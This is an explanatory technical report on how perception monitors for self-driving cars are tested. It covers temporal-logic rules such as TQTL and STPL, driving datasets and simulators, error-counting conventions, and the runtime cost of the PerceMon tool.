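# Tests of perception monitors on autonomous driving datasets and simulators

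## What does a perception monitor check, and what counts as catching an error?

A self-driving car's perception software turns readings from cameras, laser scanners (lidar) and often radar into a list of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians nearby. It relies mostly on neural networks, which make mistakes, some of them dangerous. A perception monitor is a separate and usually much simpler program that checks the output of the car's detectors and trackers and raises an alarm when that output seems wrong.

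The idea of a monitor comes from fault-tolerant engineering, where designers assume that a component will sometimes fail and add something to catch the failure in time. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list four reasons why neural networks need one. The networks learn from examples, so nobody has written a specification to check them against. Engineers can rarely trace why a network gave a particular answer. No test can cover every image that a camera might produce. And a network can be wrong with high confidence, so its confidence score is a poor guide to its errors.

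Researchers test perception monitors mostly on recorded drives and in simulators. The results are harder to compare than they appear, because a finding such as "the monitor caught 80% of errors" means little unless the reader knows what the testers considered an error and what they counted.

### From sensor frame to planner

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead. The camera image and lidar sweep from that instant make up one sensor frame. A detector, usually a neural network, takes the frame and outputs a box around her, with a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) defines a three-dimensional box by seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading.

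So far the software has only a box. A tracker then compares the new boxes with the predicted positions of objects from earlier frames and gives the pedestrian a number, say 17, as her object identity. The sequence of boxes with that number is her track, which the software can use to estimate her walking speed and direction. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) calls this two-step scheme tracking-by-detection and its output the object list.

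The planner, which decides where the car should go, uses perception's output. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple planner with five states, including road-following and hazard-stop, that changes state largely based on perception's estimates. If those estimates omit a pedestrian, such a planner will not switch to hazard-stop for that pedestrian.

A missed object is a real object, such as a pedestrian, that the detector does not report. How often this happens depends on the sensor. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) compared a lidar detector with a camera detector on average precision, a standard score that rewards detecting real objects and penalizes false detections. On pedestrians, the lidar detector scored 59.7% and the camera detector 37.0%. On bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser points, the lidar detector scored only 1.1%, compared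 with 24.5% for the camera detector.

The opposite error is the ghost object, which the detector reports where nothing exists. Dust, fog and rain reflect laser light, and Sun and colleagues found that a weak but highly elongated return is a strong sign of a ghost object. A tracker can prolong a ghost by carrying its track forward, much as it can bridge a short gap in the detection of a real pedestrian.

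Class changes also begin in the detector, which typically assigns a new class in every frame. It may label the pedestrian a "pedestrian" in one frame and a "cyclist" in the next, and a planner that models cyclists as faster will predict a different path for her. Identity switches begin in the tracker. It may renumber her as 23 after she passes behind a parked van, or swap her number with another walker's when they cross paths. In both cases, the speed estimate then uses the wrong history.

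Pedestrians are hard to track even for the best published methods. In June 2026, the leading car tracker scored 83.16% and the leading pedestrian tracker 54.69% on the public ranking for the KITTI driving dataset, cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*. The score, HOTA, combines how well a method finds objects with how well it keeps track of which object is which over time.

Some cars do not use this chain of detector, tracker and planner. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that go from sensor data to a planned path without explicit perception tasks. A monitor that reads the object list has no input in such a car.

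### What the monitor has to go on

A perception monitor has to work without ground truth, the labels researchers use to judge perception afterwards, because those labels don't exist at run time. Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors that sit outside the perception network by their inputs. Some inspect the camera image before the network receives it, to catch a dirty lens or unfamiliar weather. Others read values from the network's hidden layers, check its outputs, or compare those outputs with data from a different sensor. The advantage of checking outputs is that they are exactly what the rest of the car will act on. But they carry little detail, so the monitor also needs context, usually from neighbouring frames or a second source.

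A temporal-logic rule formally states how detected objects must behave from one frame to the next, in a form that a program can evaluate. For example, a rule might require that if a pedestrian appears well inside the image with confidence above 0.7, the next frame contains the same identity, still as a pedestrian, with confidence above 0.5. Someone has to choose these two thresholds. The monitor checks the rule for every identity in every frame and raises an alarm wherever the rule is false. Engineers can write such rules in Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) or in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which adds reasoning about regions and overlap.

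A consistency check compares outputs that should agree. Ferreira and colleagues describe one in which the monitor compares the detector's results on nearly identical images from two cameras on the car. If the detector draws a box around a pedestrian in the first image but not in the second, it has probably missed her in the second. The check doesn't use any theory of how pedestrians behave. A mismatch alone also doesn't show which output is wrong, because the box in the first image could be a false detection.

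Temporal-logic rules and consistency checks overlap, because outputs can also disagree over time. When an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames, a fault called flickering, the outputs are inconsistent. An engineer could write a rule against flickering as a temporal-logic formula, but in practice researchers often write it as a model assertion, a short handwritten function that takes the model's inputs and outputs and signals a likely error. An engineer using temporal logic states the rule in a language with fixed meanings and leaves the evaluation to a general program, whereas a consistency check requires writing the comparison directly.

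Both approaches miss some errors because of the inputs they use. The example rule begins "if a pedestrian appears", so a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame never triggers it, and the object list still looks consistent. A second sensor may reveal the missed pedestrian if it does not fail in the same conditions. A persistent false detection, such as a life-size figure on a poster that the detector reports as a person in frame after frame, satisfies the rule as a real pedestrian would.

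Correct output can also break a rule. When the pedestrian walks behind the van, her box should disappear, and the monitor will raise a false alarm unless the rule includes an exception for hidden objects.

### Where the ground truth comes from

To tell whether an alarm was justified, researchers need to know what was really there during the drive. Most published tests take their drives from one of three datasets recorded from real cars (KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open) or from the simulator CARLA.

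| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or simulated | Real: Karlsruhe, daytime | Real: Boston and Singapore, some night and rain | Real: San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, some night | Simulated towns |
| Sensors | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | Chosen by the user |
| Length of scenes | Varies | 20 s | 20 s | Chosen by the user |
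| Frame rate | 10 Hz | Cameras 12 Hz, lidar 20 Hz, radar 13 Hz | 10 Hz | Chosen by the user |
| Rate of labelled frames | 10 Hz | 2 Hz | 10 Hz | Every frame |
| Source of ground truth | Hired annotators, with online workers for pedestrians' outlines | Expert annotators, several validation steps | Trained annotators, with separate labels for lidar and camera | The simulator's own record |

The KITTI lidar scans a full circle, but *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) provides labels only for objects within view of a forward-facing camera. If a lidar detector correctly reports a pedestrian behind the car, no label will match, and a careless evaluation would count the detection as a false positive.

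nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, and Caesar and colleagues had annotators label two frames in each second. That makes 40 labelled frames per scene, with about six camera images for every one that carries labels. An error that flashes up and is gone within a third of a second can fall entirely between two labels. Researchers can fill in the intermediate positions by interpolation, and Caesar and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that 2 Hz labels stand up well to this. The labelling rate also affects any rule about what must happen "in the next frame", since a walking pedestrian covers some 70 centimetres in half a second.

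Waymo Open has grown, so two papers that name it may have used different data. The paper by Sun and colleagues describes 1,150 scenes and about 230,000 labelled lidar frames, while Waymo now lists 2,030 scenes and 390,000 frames in its perception dataset.

CARLA gives users the exact position and bounding box of every moving object (Dosovitskiy et al.). These labels contain no human labelling errors, but they include people hidden behind buildings, so the experimenter must decide which objects a detector could reasonably have detected. The 2017 version offered only cameras and artificial sensors that return perfect depth and object classes; the software now also simulates lidar, as *CARJAN* (2025) notes of version 0.9.15. CARLA is also the only one of the four that allows closed-loop tests, in which an alarm can make the car brake and so change what happens next. The recordings allow only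 replay evaluation, in which the monitor's output cannot affect what the car does.

### When is an output wrong?

To decide which outputs are errors, an evaluator needs both labels and a rule for matching reported boxes to labelled ones. The choice of rule matters most for pedestrians. KITTI's evaluators match boxes by overlap, and for a pedestrian they require the area or volume shared by the two boxes to be at least half of the total they cover together. Caesar and colleagues match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits from half a metre to four metres.

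If a detector places the box for a 60-centimetre-wide pedestrian 70 centimetres too far to the left, the reported box and the true box do not touch. Matching by overlap counts two errors, a missed object and a false detection, while matching by centre distance with a two-metre limit counts none. Whether a monitor that stays silent has missed two errors or behaved correctly therefore depends on the matching rule. The effect is large in real data. When Caesar and colleagues applied overlap matching to published detectors, average precision for small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles was zero.

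Other conventions also affect what counts as an error. cvlibs leaves out objects less than 25 pixels tall and does not penalise a tracker for reporting a seated person as a pedestrian. In February 2021 the organisers began counting a new identity number after a gap in a track as an identity switch, and they recalculated the results of every listed method. A monitor for identity switches would have had different errors to find before and after the change, on the same video and with the same trackers.

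### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

Once the evaluator has marked each output correct or wrong, the monitor's performance fits in a four-cell table. Suppose a test covers 1,000 frames and perception is wrong in 50 of them.

| | Perception wrong | Perception correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Monitor stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

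The detection rate, or recall, is the share of actual errors that the monitor flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of error-free frames that it flags (95 out of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that point to an actual error (40 out of 135, or about 30%). At ten frames per second, the whole test lasts 100 seconds, so a 10% false alarm rate averages nearly one false alarm per second.

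Researchers use the same error terms for detectors and monitors, which can cause confusion. A detector's false positive is a ghost object, meaning one that isn't there, while a monitor's false positive is a false alarm, meaning that the monitor flagged correct perception. Some tracking benchmarks, including nuScenes, also list "false alarms per frame" as a measure of the tracker, but this metric counts ghost objects.

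Accuracy, the share of all frames that the monitor classifies correctly, is a poor summary. The monitor in the table reaches 89.5%, but one that never raised an alarm would reach 95%.

Precision has a different weakness, since it depends on how common errors are in the test. Fertig and colleagues tested a monitor of the object list on nuScenes. They knew of no public driving dataset with labelled anomalies in tracked objects, so they made their own by adding about 5 metres per second to an object's speed at a single moment, and they used equal numbers of altered and unaltered objects. With the false alarm rate at 5%, the monitor caught 52.9% of the altered objects. At those rates, about 91% of the alarms would be correct on this test set, but only about 10% would be correct if one object in a hundred were faulty. Unlike precision, the detection rate and the false alarm rate do not depend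 on the share of faulty objects, at least while the errors themselves stay similar.

Most monitors compute a score that is higher when an error seems more likely, and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Researchers often fix one rate and report the other. Some report the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. AUROC does not show how the monitor performs at the low false alarm rates a car would need.

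### Frames, objects, tracks and scenes

The 1,000 items in the table were frames. Counting something else would have changed the figures, even with the same monitor.

An example scene in the style of nuScenes has 40 labelled frames and ten real objects, all in view throughout. The detector misses a pedestrian in frames 11 to 18 and two parked cars in frames 11 and 12. The monitor flags the pedestrian's broken track in frames 11 and 12, but it never flags the missing cars. It then flags nothing until frames 25 to 28, when it flags a cyclist whom the detector has reported correctly.

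| Unit of counting | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Object in a frame | 2 of 12 (17%) | 4 of 388 (1%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Track | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Scene | 1 of 1 (100%) | No error-free scene | 1 of 1 (100%) |

A paper can report a lower false alarm rate by counting objects, because the many correct boxes in each frame increase the denominator, or a higher detection rate by counting scenes. Counting by frame can also credit a monitor for a false alarm. If the monitor had flagged the correctly detected cyclist in frame 13, where the pedestrian was missing, the frame would have counted as a caught error.

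Papers also name the units differently. Fertig and colleagues count by object, but their "object" is a series of at least eight time steps, called a track in this report. A track with one corrupted moment counts as one anomaly, and an alarm on that track counts as catching it.

Counting errors by frame gives long errors more weight than short ones, but counting them by track does not. The length of an error matters a good deal in driving. Caesar and colleagues argue that many short breaks in a track may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds, so they added a measure of the longest gap. Among the trackers they compared, the one that relied on camera detections broke its tracks most often but had the shortest gaps. A monitor scored by the number of broken tracks would therefore have the most errors to flag in that tracker, even though that tracker was the least likely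 to lose a pedestrian for long.

None of these counts reflects how dangerous an error is. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian on a crossing with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the car's behaviour. Each counts as one error, and a monitor gets the same credit for catching either.

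## What have temporal-logic rules found in recorded driving data?

Researchers have used temporal-logic rules to find class changes in short stretches of detector output and doubtful labels in KITTI. The most detailed study gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, so it doesn't show how reliable the rules' warnings would be in a car.

### From signals to objects

Engineers who test control systems often write requirements in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which describes how measured quantities change over time. A typical STL rule is "Within two seconds of the brake command, the speed is below 10 km/h." This rule works because the car has exactly one speed at every moment. A detector's output, however, has no fixed list of quantities, because one frame may contain four objects and the next three. A rule about pedestrians has to cover people the engineer could not list in advance.

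Adel Dokhanchi and three colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to deal with this. The same four people explain what it adds to STL in a patent application, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020). Quantifiers let a rule cover every object in a frame or require at least one object of some kind. A freeze operator stores the time of a frame so that a later part of the rule can refer to an object's class or confidence at that moment.

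### One rule, symbol by symbol

One reason for a rule that objects must keep their class is a fatal accident in 2018, when an Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) write in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing her class and so could not predict her path.

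Their class rule has two parts. An object without a class must get one within a second, and an object with a class must keep it. With shorter variable names, the second part is:

□ ∀a@x. ( C(a) > 0 → □ ∀b. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a) → C(b) = C(a) ) )

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | What follows must hold in this frame and in every later one |
| ∀a@x. | Take each object a in the frame, and store the frame as x |
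| C(a) > 0 → | If a has a class (0 stands for "no class yet"), then |
| □ ∀b. | in this frame and every later one, for each object b, |
| F − x ≥ 1 | if at least one frame has passed since x (F is the current frame number) |
| ∧ b = a → | and b has the same identity as a, then |
| C(b) = C(a) | b's class now must equal a's class in frame x |

Suppose the detector reports pedestrian 17 in frame 1. The monitor stores x = 1 and looks for number 17 in frames 2, 3, 4 and so on. If number 17 is a cyclist in frame 5, the last line of the table is false, and so is the whole formula. The first □ makes the monitor repeat the search from each later frame. Without the freeze operator "@x", both C(a) and C(b) would refer to the current frame, so the formula would only compare a class with itself.

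If number 17 disappears, no object b matches it, so a pedestrian who disappears for good does not break this rule by doing so. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' English description of the rule requires the class to stay the same until the object disappears, but the formula has no such limit. If number 17 walks behind a van and comes out labelled as a cyclist, that also violates the formula.

The formula is either true or false for a whole recording, so one class change in an hour of driving makes it false, just as a hundred would. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a softer version for detectors that cannot meet this rule, which requires the right class in at least four frames out of five.

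### A cyclist lost for two frames

Fainekos and colleagues describe a TQTL test in which a car follows a cyclist. Whenever the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, their rule requires it to report the same object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in each of the next five frames.

They ran SqueezeDet, a small neural-network detector, on KITTI recordings and matched the objects from frame to frame by hand. In the recording they discuss, the rule failed because SqueezeDet reported a pedestrian instead of a cyclist at the same place in frames 84 and 85. The recording passed after they relaxed the rule to accept a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 and a box centre less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's.

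The same two frames were an error under one rule and acceptable under the other. Fainekos and colleagues say the choice of rule depends on the rest of the car's software, because the relaxed rule makes sense only if the motion predictor can handle a cyclist being briefly misclassified as a pedestrian. The test shows that a monitor can find a known kind of error in real detector output. But it used only one recording, with objects matched by hand, so it cannot show how often the monitor would find such errors or raise false alarms.

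TQTL can also return a number instead of "true" or "false", hence the "quality" in its name. A positive number means the data satisfy the rule. A comparison such as "confidence above 0.7" returns the margin, so a confidence of 0.75 gives 0.05. A comparison of classes has no margin, so a match gives plus infinity and a mismatch gives minus infinity. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

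Under these definitions, the cyclist rule can make a complete loss of detection look like a near miss. Suppose SqueezeDet reports a cyclist with confidence 0.75 and loses her in the next frame. The rule's condition has a value of 0.05, and its requirement has a value of minus infinity. Because "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", the value of the whole rule is the larger of −0.05 and minus infinity, which is −0.05. This value measures how far the 0.7 threshold would have to rise before the rule no longer applied to her, not how severe the error was.

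### Comparing detectors without labels

Much of the interest in TQTL comes from the prospect of avoiding hand labelling, which is slow and expensive. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* that the cyclist rule needs no ground truth, because the monitor compares the detector's output only with the detector's earlier output.

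*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) used TQTL in this way to compare SqueezeDet with YOLO, another widely used detector. The paper presented the method as an alternative to scoring detectors against labels. In an announcement by USC's Viterbi engineering school, Balakrishnan said the method would help developers find errors faster and use them for further training.

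A comparison of this kind measures only consistency, so ranking detectors by violations alone can favor the worse one. A detector that labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame never breaks the class rule, but one that labels the cyclist correctly in nine frames out of ten does.

In *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, Mallick and colleagues (2023) set out to show, without labels, that pedestrian detection gets worse in the dark. They applied a YOLO model trained on ordinary driving data to poorly lit videos and counted violations of TQTL consistency rules with PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) that checks such rules as the data arrive. They also proposed using TQTL for differential testing, in which researchers run two models on the same input and look for differences. This can expose errors that leave a single detector's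 output steady, because the second detector may be right where the first is wrong.

### What STPL adds

TQTL can refer to the coordinates of a box, as the 40-pixel test does, but it cannot express conditions on the area inside. It therefore cannot express two simple checks from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, that objects do not "teleport" between frames and that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point.

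Their own logic, STPL, combines TQTL with a logic of space. It treats the box around object a as a set of points, written σ(a). The expression σ(a) ⊓ σ(b) stands for the region that two boxes share, and σ(a) ⊔ σ(b) for everything that either box covers. A rule can test whether such a region is empty, or measure its area. For example, a car's box should normally overlap its own position of a moment ago. STPL can express this as:

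Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) / Area(σ(b)) ≥ 0.1

Here a is a car in the frame where it first appears, and b is the same car one to three frames later. If the region shared by their boxes covers less than a tenth of the later box, either the frames are too far apart or the detection or identity is wrong.

STPL can also combine regions over time. The intersection of a box's positions in four successive frames is the patch of the image that the object covered in all four, and their union is the area it covered in at least one. This extra expressive power takes more computing time, and STPL, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues define it, returns only "true" or "false", without TQTL's margins.

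### Six frames from KITTI

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried most of their rules on six successive KITTI frames, in which SqueezeDet reported 20 boxes. They assigned the identities by hand. The class rule failed because of object 2:

| Frame | Class of object 2 | Confidence | Left and right edges of its box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
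| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The change between frames 1 and 2 is a real detector error. The two boxes share about three quarters of the area they cover together, so they almost certainly surround the same cyclist, whom SqueezeDet misclassified as a pedestrian in frame 2.

In frame 4, by contrast, box 2 is suddenly half as wide and nearly coincides with a pedestrian box that was numbered 3 one frame earlier. The number 2 has moved to another box, so the apparent class change is an identity error. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that identities get mixed up in these frames. The last two of the four class changes in the table come from such numbering errors. The rule is violated either way, but counting every violation as a class error by the detector would double the true number.

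The numbering also made another rule fail, one that requires a new object to remain for the next two frames. Pedestrian 4 appears in frame 0 and is missing from frame 1, so the rule fails. But SqueezeDet still detected the same pedestrian in frame 1, 16 pixels further to the right and numbered 3.

A rule about confidence worked better. It forbids confidence from dropping by more than a tenth within two seconds unless the frame rate is low. The data violated it when the detection confidence for the cyclist fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The violation was a useful warning because the detected class changed two frames after the 0.75 reading.

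Some rules in the study can fail without a perception error. One requires that the boxes around cars never grow, which holds when the traffic ahead moves at least as fast as the test car. It failed because the box around a car grew by about 1.5% between two frames. The test car may have been catching up, or the detector may have drawn the box slightly differently, and neither is a perception error. Other rules passed only because nothing in the six frames met their conditions.

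### Doubtful labels in 17 of 21 sequences

For their largest search, Hekmatnejad and colleagues used KITTI's human labels in place of a detector's output. Under their rule, if an object has high confidence, is not close to the edge of the image and is missing from the next frame, another object must be hiding it. To test this, the monitor checks for a second box that overlaps the object's box, either in the same frame or from one frame to the next.

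KITTI's annotators also graded how much of each object was hidden, with labels such as "partly occluded" and "largely occluded". Hekmatnejad and colleagues used the rule to check the "largely occluded" labels in the 21 labelled tracking sequences and found inconsistencies in 17. In sequence 0008, which has 390 images, the monitor flagged frames 11, 15 and 261. In each of these frames, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame, and the new label did not fit the way annotators had used it elsewhere.

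The figure of 17 out of 21 may overstate how common the problem is, because it counts every sequence with at least one doubtful label. In sequence 0008, the monitor flagged three of 390 frames, or less than 1%.

A flag also does not prove that the label is wrong. A hedge or a wall can hide most of a car, but KITTI's tracking labels have no boxes for hedges and walls, so the monitor would detect nothing in front of the car and flag a correct label. Annotators also have only a few grades to choose from, so the grade has to change at some frame as a car gradually goes out of sight. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show pictures of the three flagged cars in sequence 0008 and treat their labels as wrong. They do not report how many flags there were in the 17 sequences or how many anyone checked.

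Even so, the search was useful. Researchers rely on occlusion labels to decide which objects a detector could reasonably have seen, and a program that picks out three suspicious frames from 390 saves a person from checking them all. A few false alarms do little harm here because the person can quickly dismiss them, but they would do more harm in a moving car that brakes at each alarm.

### Two lidar examples from nuScenes

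Hekmatnejad and colleagues also applied STPL to lidar labels from nuScenes, in two short examples.

In one case, a car is visible in the camera image but missing from the lidar labels because no laser points have landed on it. One frame later, some points land on it and the label appears. The rule requires any car close ahead and driving towards the test car to have been labelled further away in the previous frame. This car had no earlier label, so the rule was violated.

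The rule has found a missed car, but only in the frame where the car appeared, when the planner had already received its position. Engineers could still learn from such an alarm that the lidar had missed something, but it would do little to help the driving. The rule could also raise false alarms, because a car that turns in from a side street is also absent from the previous frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that a version based on traffic lanes would be more realistic.

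The other example shows an exception working as intended. Two cars are driving to the left of the test car, in the same direction. For two frames, one hides the other from both the lidar and the cameras. The annotators kept a box around the hidden car, although the box contains no laser points. A simple rule against empty boxes would flag this as a ghost object. The STPL rule allows an empty box while another car blocks the view, and the data satisfied it. To write this rule, Hekmatnejad and colleagues had to add a function to STPL that tests whether two cars are both visible from a given position.

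These examples show that engineers can write rules for a missed object and for a hidden one, and that the rules give the intended answer in scenes chosen to illustrate them. We can't tell from these examples how often the same rules would raise alarms in the thousands of other labelled frames in nuScenes.

### Why there is no detection rate

Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their rules on human labels, except for the six SqueezeDet frames. Further runs on the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset measured only computing time. The study reports no detection rate, false alarm rate or count of correct alarms.

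Calculating a detection rate requires both a perception system's output and the ground truth, but in all their examples the monitor receives only one of the two. That suits their aim, which was to design a logic and show what it can express.

KITTI would have allowed such a test. A researcher could run SqueezeDet on all 21 labelled sequences, use the labels to list its class changes and missed objects, and count how many of them broke a rule. The violations in error-free frames would give the false alarm rate. Rules that check the labels themselves are harder to test, because there is no better set of labels to compare them with. People would have to inspect every flagged label to find the precision, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many errors the monitor had missed.

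Results on human labels are also a poor guide to how the rules would perform on a detector's output. Annotators check and correct their work, and they can look ahead in the recording to see where a hidden car reappears. A detector loses objects in some frames, draws its boxes slightly differently in each frame and reports some objects twice, as SqueezeDet may have done with the cyclist. A rule that flags three frames out of 390 on clean labels could flag far more on a detector's output. Some of the extra alarms would be correct and some would be false, and the published results give no way to predict the proportions.

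### Searching for situations

*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) uses the same spatial logic differently, to search perception streams for patterns. Programmers search text with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "one or more digits followed by a letter". In a spatial regular expression, each position in the pattern describes a frame instead of a character. For example, an engineer can search for one or more frames in which a pedestrian's box overlaps a car's, then one or more in which a pedestrian is clear of all cars, then one or more in which the boxes overlap again.

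Anderson and colleagues searched the Woven Planet Perception dataset, which grew out of Lyft's self-driving project and has 360 scenes with more than 1.2 million labelled objects. The pattern with the pedestrian and the car matched 336 stretches of at least three frames. They also searched for pedestrians whose boxes overlap a cyclist's and found 62 matches. They chose this second pattern because detectors are likely to confuse the two classes when their boxes overlap, and developers could use the matches to train a detector on difficult cases.

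They also connected their search tool to CARLA and ran it during a simulation of a town with 50 vehicles and 20 pedestrians. One search reported each frame in which a vehicle and a pedestrian overlapped. Another looked for a cyclist who stayed within a metre of the car's front left side for 300 frames, or five seconds. The boxes came from the simulator's record, so these runs did not test a detector either.

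All these matches are situations in the labels, not perception errors. The 62 matches of a pedestrian passing in front of a cyclist, for example, are ordinary events. The method could still help test monitors by finding the scenes in which a detector is most likely to fail.

The patterns also cannot track one object from frame to frame, so "a pedestrian" in the first part of a pattern and "a pedestrian" in the next may be different people. Some of the 336 matches may therefore show one person half hidden by a car and another walking in the open. Anderson and colleagues recommend checking the matches with STPL, which can require the object to be the same across frames.

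## Can logic monitors keep pace with a moving car?

At ten frames per second, a monitor has 100 milliseconds to check each frame before the next one arrives. PerceMon, the tool that Mallick and colleagues used to count violations in dark videos, takes less than one millisecond to check a short rule when ten objects are in view. The time rises steeply with more objects or more complicated rules. Even a fast monitor can raise its alarm late, because some rules can't be evaluated until later frames arrive.

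### One frame's path through PerceMon

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the CARLA simulator through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which lets separate programs exchange messages. A program publishes its data under a named topic, and any program that needs the data subscribes to that topic. Each frame takes five steps:

1. CARLA renders the view from the car's camera, and a ROS connector publishes the image.
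2. The YOLO detector receives the image and publishes its detections.
3. The DeepSORT tracker adds the object identities and publishes the result.
4. PerceMon receives this and stores it in a buffer. The rules determine the buffer's size, which is the number of earlier and later frames they refer to.
5. PerceMon evaluates each rule and returns a verdict for the frame.

If a rule refers to later frames, PerceMon has to wait for them before it can report a result. The result then applies to an older frame than the one the planner is using.

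The tests used two simulated scenes in which detectors often fail. In one, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In the other, a half-hidden pedestrian suddenly crosses in front of the car. Balakrishnan and colleagues added one to ten other vehicles to see how computing time grew with traffic.

### A rule that notices the return but not the loss

The first rule, "consistent detections", applies to every object detected in the current frame with confidence above 0.8, unless it is near the edge of the image. An object with the same ID must appear in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to catch detectors that detect an object with high confidence and then miss it or detect it with low confidence.

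The rule detects such a loss only when the object reappears. Suppose YOLO reports pedestrian 17 with confidence 0.9, misses her for eight frames and then reports her at 0.9 again. PerceMon raises no alarm during the gap because the rule applies only to objects in the current frame. It raises one when she reappears, which at ten frames per second is 0.8 seconds after the loss. If her confidence recovers in steps, from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.85, PerceMon never raises an alarm.

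Swapping the two frames would fix this. If every object clearly visible in the previous frame had to appear in the current one, the alarm would come in the first frame without her. That version also needs only current and past frames, so it would not have to wait for later ones.

Like the nuScenes rule about approaching cars, this rule can raise a false alarm when an object comes into view. If the hidden pedestrian steps out in the middle of the image and YOLO immediately detects her with confidence above 0.8, the rule raises an alarm because she was not in the previous frame. The cut-off at the image edges prevents such alarms only for objects that enter from the side.

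### An overlap rule that almost never fails

The second rule is meant to catch boxes that jump. As Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it in words, each object's box must overlap its own box in the previous frame by more than 30%. The printed formula is much weaker. For each object in the current frame, it requires only that some object in the previous frame meet this condition: if the two objects have the same identity, their boxes overlap enough.

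The trouble comes from combining "some object" with "if". In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the previous frame contained pedestrian 17 and parked car 4, and the pedestrian's box has now jumped to the other side of the image. The monitor checks whether at least one object in the previous frame makes the statement true. Car 4 does because its number isn't 17, so the rule passes. Any other object would have the same effect, so a jump can break the rule only if the jumping object was alone in the previous frame.

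The preprint by Balakrishnan and colleagues has the same formula. The software may contain a correct version, but with several vehicles in view, the printed rule could not have caught a single jump.

Two repairs are possible, and they treat new objects differently. The first replaces "some object" with "every object", as Hekmatnejad and colleagues do in their overlap rule. An object that was absent from the previous frame then passes, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second keeps "some object" but replaces "if … then" with "and", so the previous frame must contain an object with the same identity and enough overlap. Every new object then breaks the rule in its first frame.

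### Measured times

Balakrishnan and colleagues recorded how long PerceMon took to evaluate each rule on a new frame:

| Average number of objects | Consistent detections | 30% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 microseconds | 7.3 microseconds |
| 5 | 14 microseconds | 23 microseconds |
| 10 | 540 microseconds | 630 microseconds |

With ten objects, both rules together take about 1.2 milliseconds to check, or just over 1% of the time between frames at ten frames per second. A car at 60 km/h travels about two centimetres in those 1.2 milliseconds.

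These figures cover only the rules. A complete system also has to run the detector and tracker and pass messages between programs, which can take longer than checking the rules. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) measured a different monitor for ROS 2, the current version of ROS, and found that it added about 5 to 8 milliseconds to each action call, a request for another program to carry out a task. An action call involves several messages and has nothing to do with perception, so the figure doesn't apply directly to PerceMon, but it shows that the communication around a monitor can take several times as long as checking PerceMon's rules.

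Balakrishnan and colleagues report computing time but not how often YOLO lost the cyclist, how many alarms PerceMon raised or how many of those alarms were correct. They could have counted all three using CARLA's record of where everything was. Fainekos and colleagues show PerceMon running on six successive frames from MOT, a collection of videos for testing trackers, and say that it detects occlusions before they happen, but six frames are too few to show how often such warnings are right.

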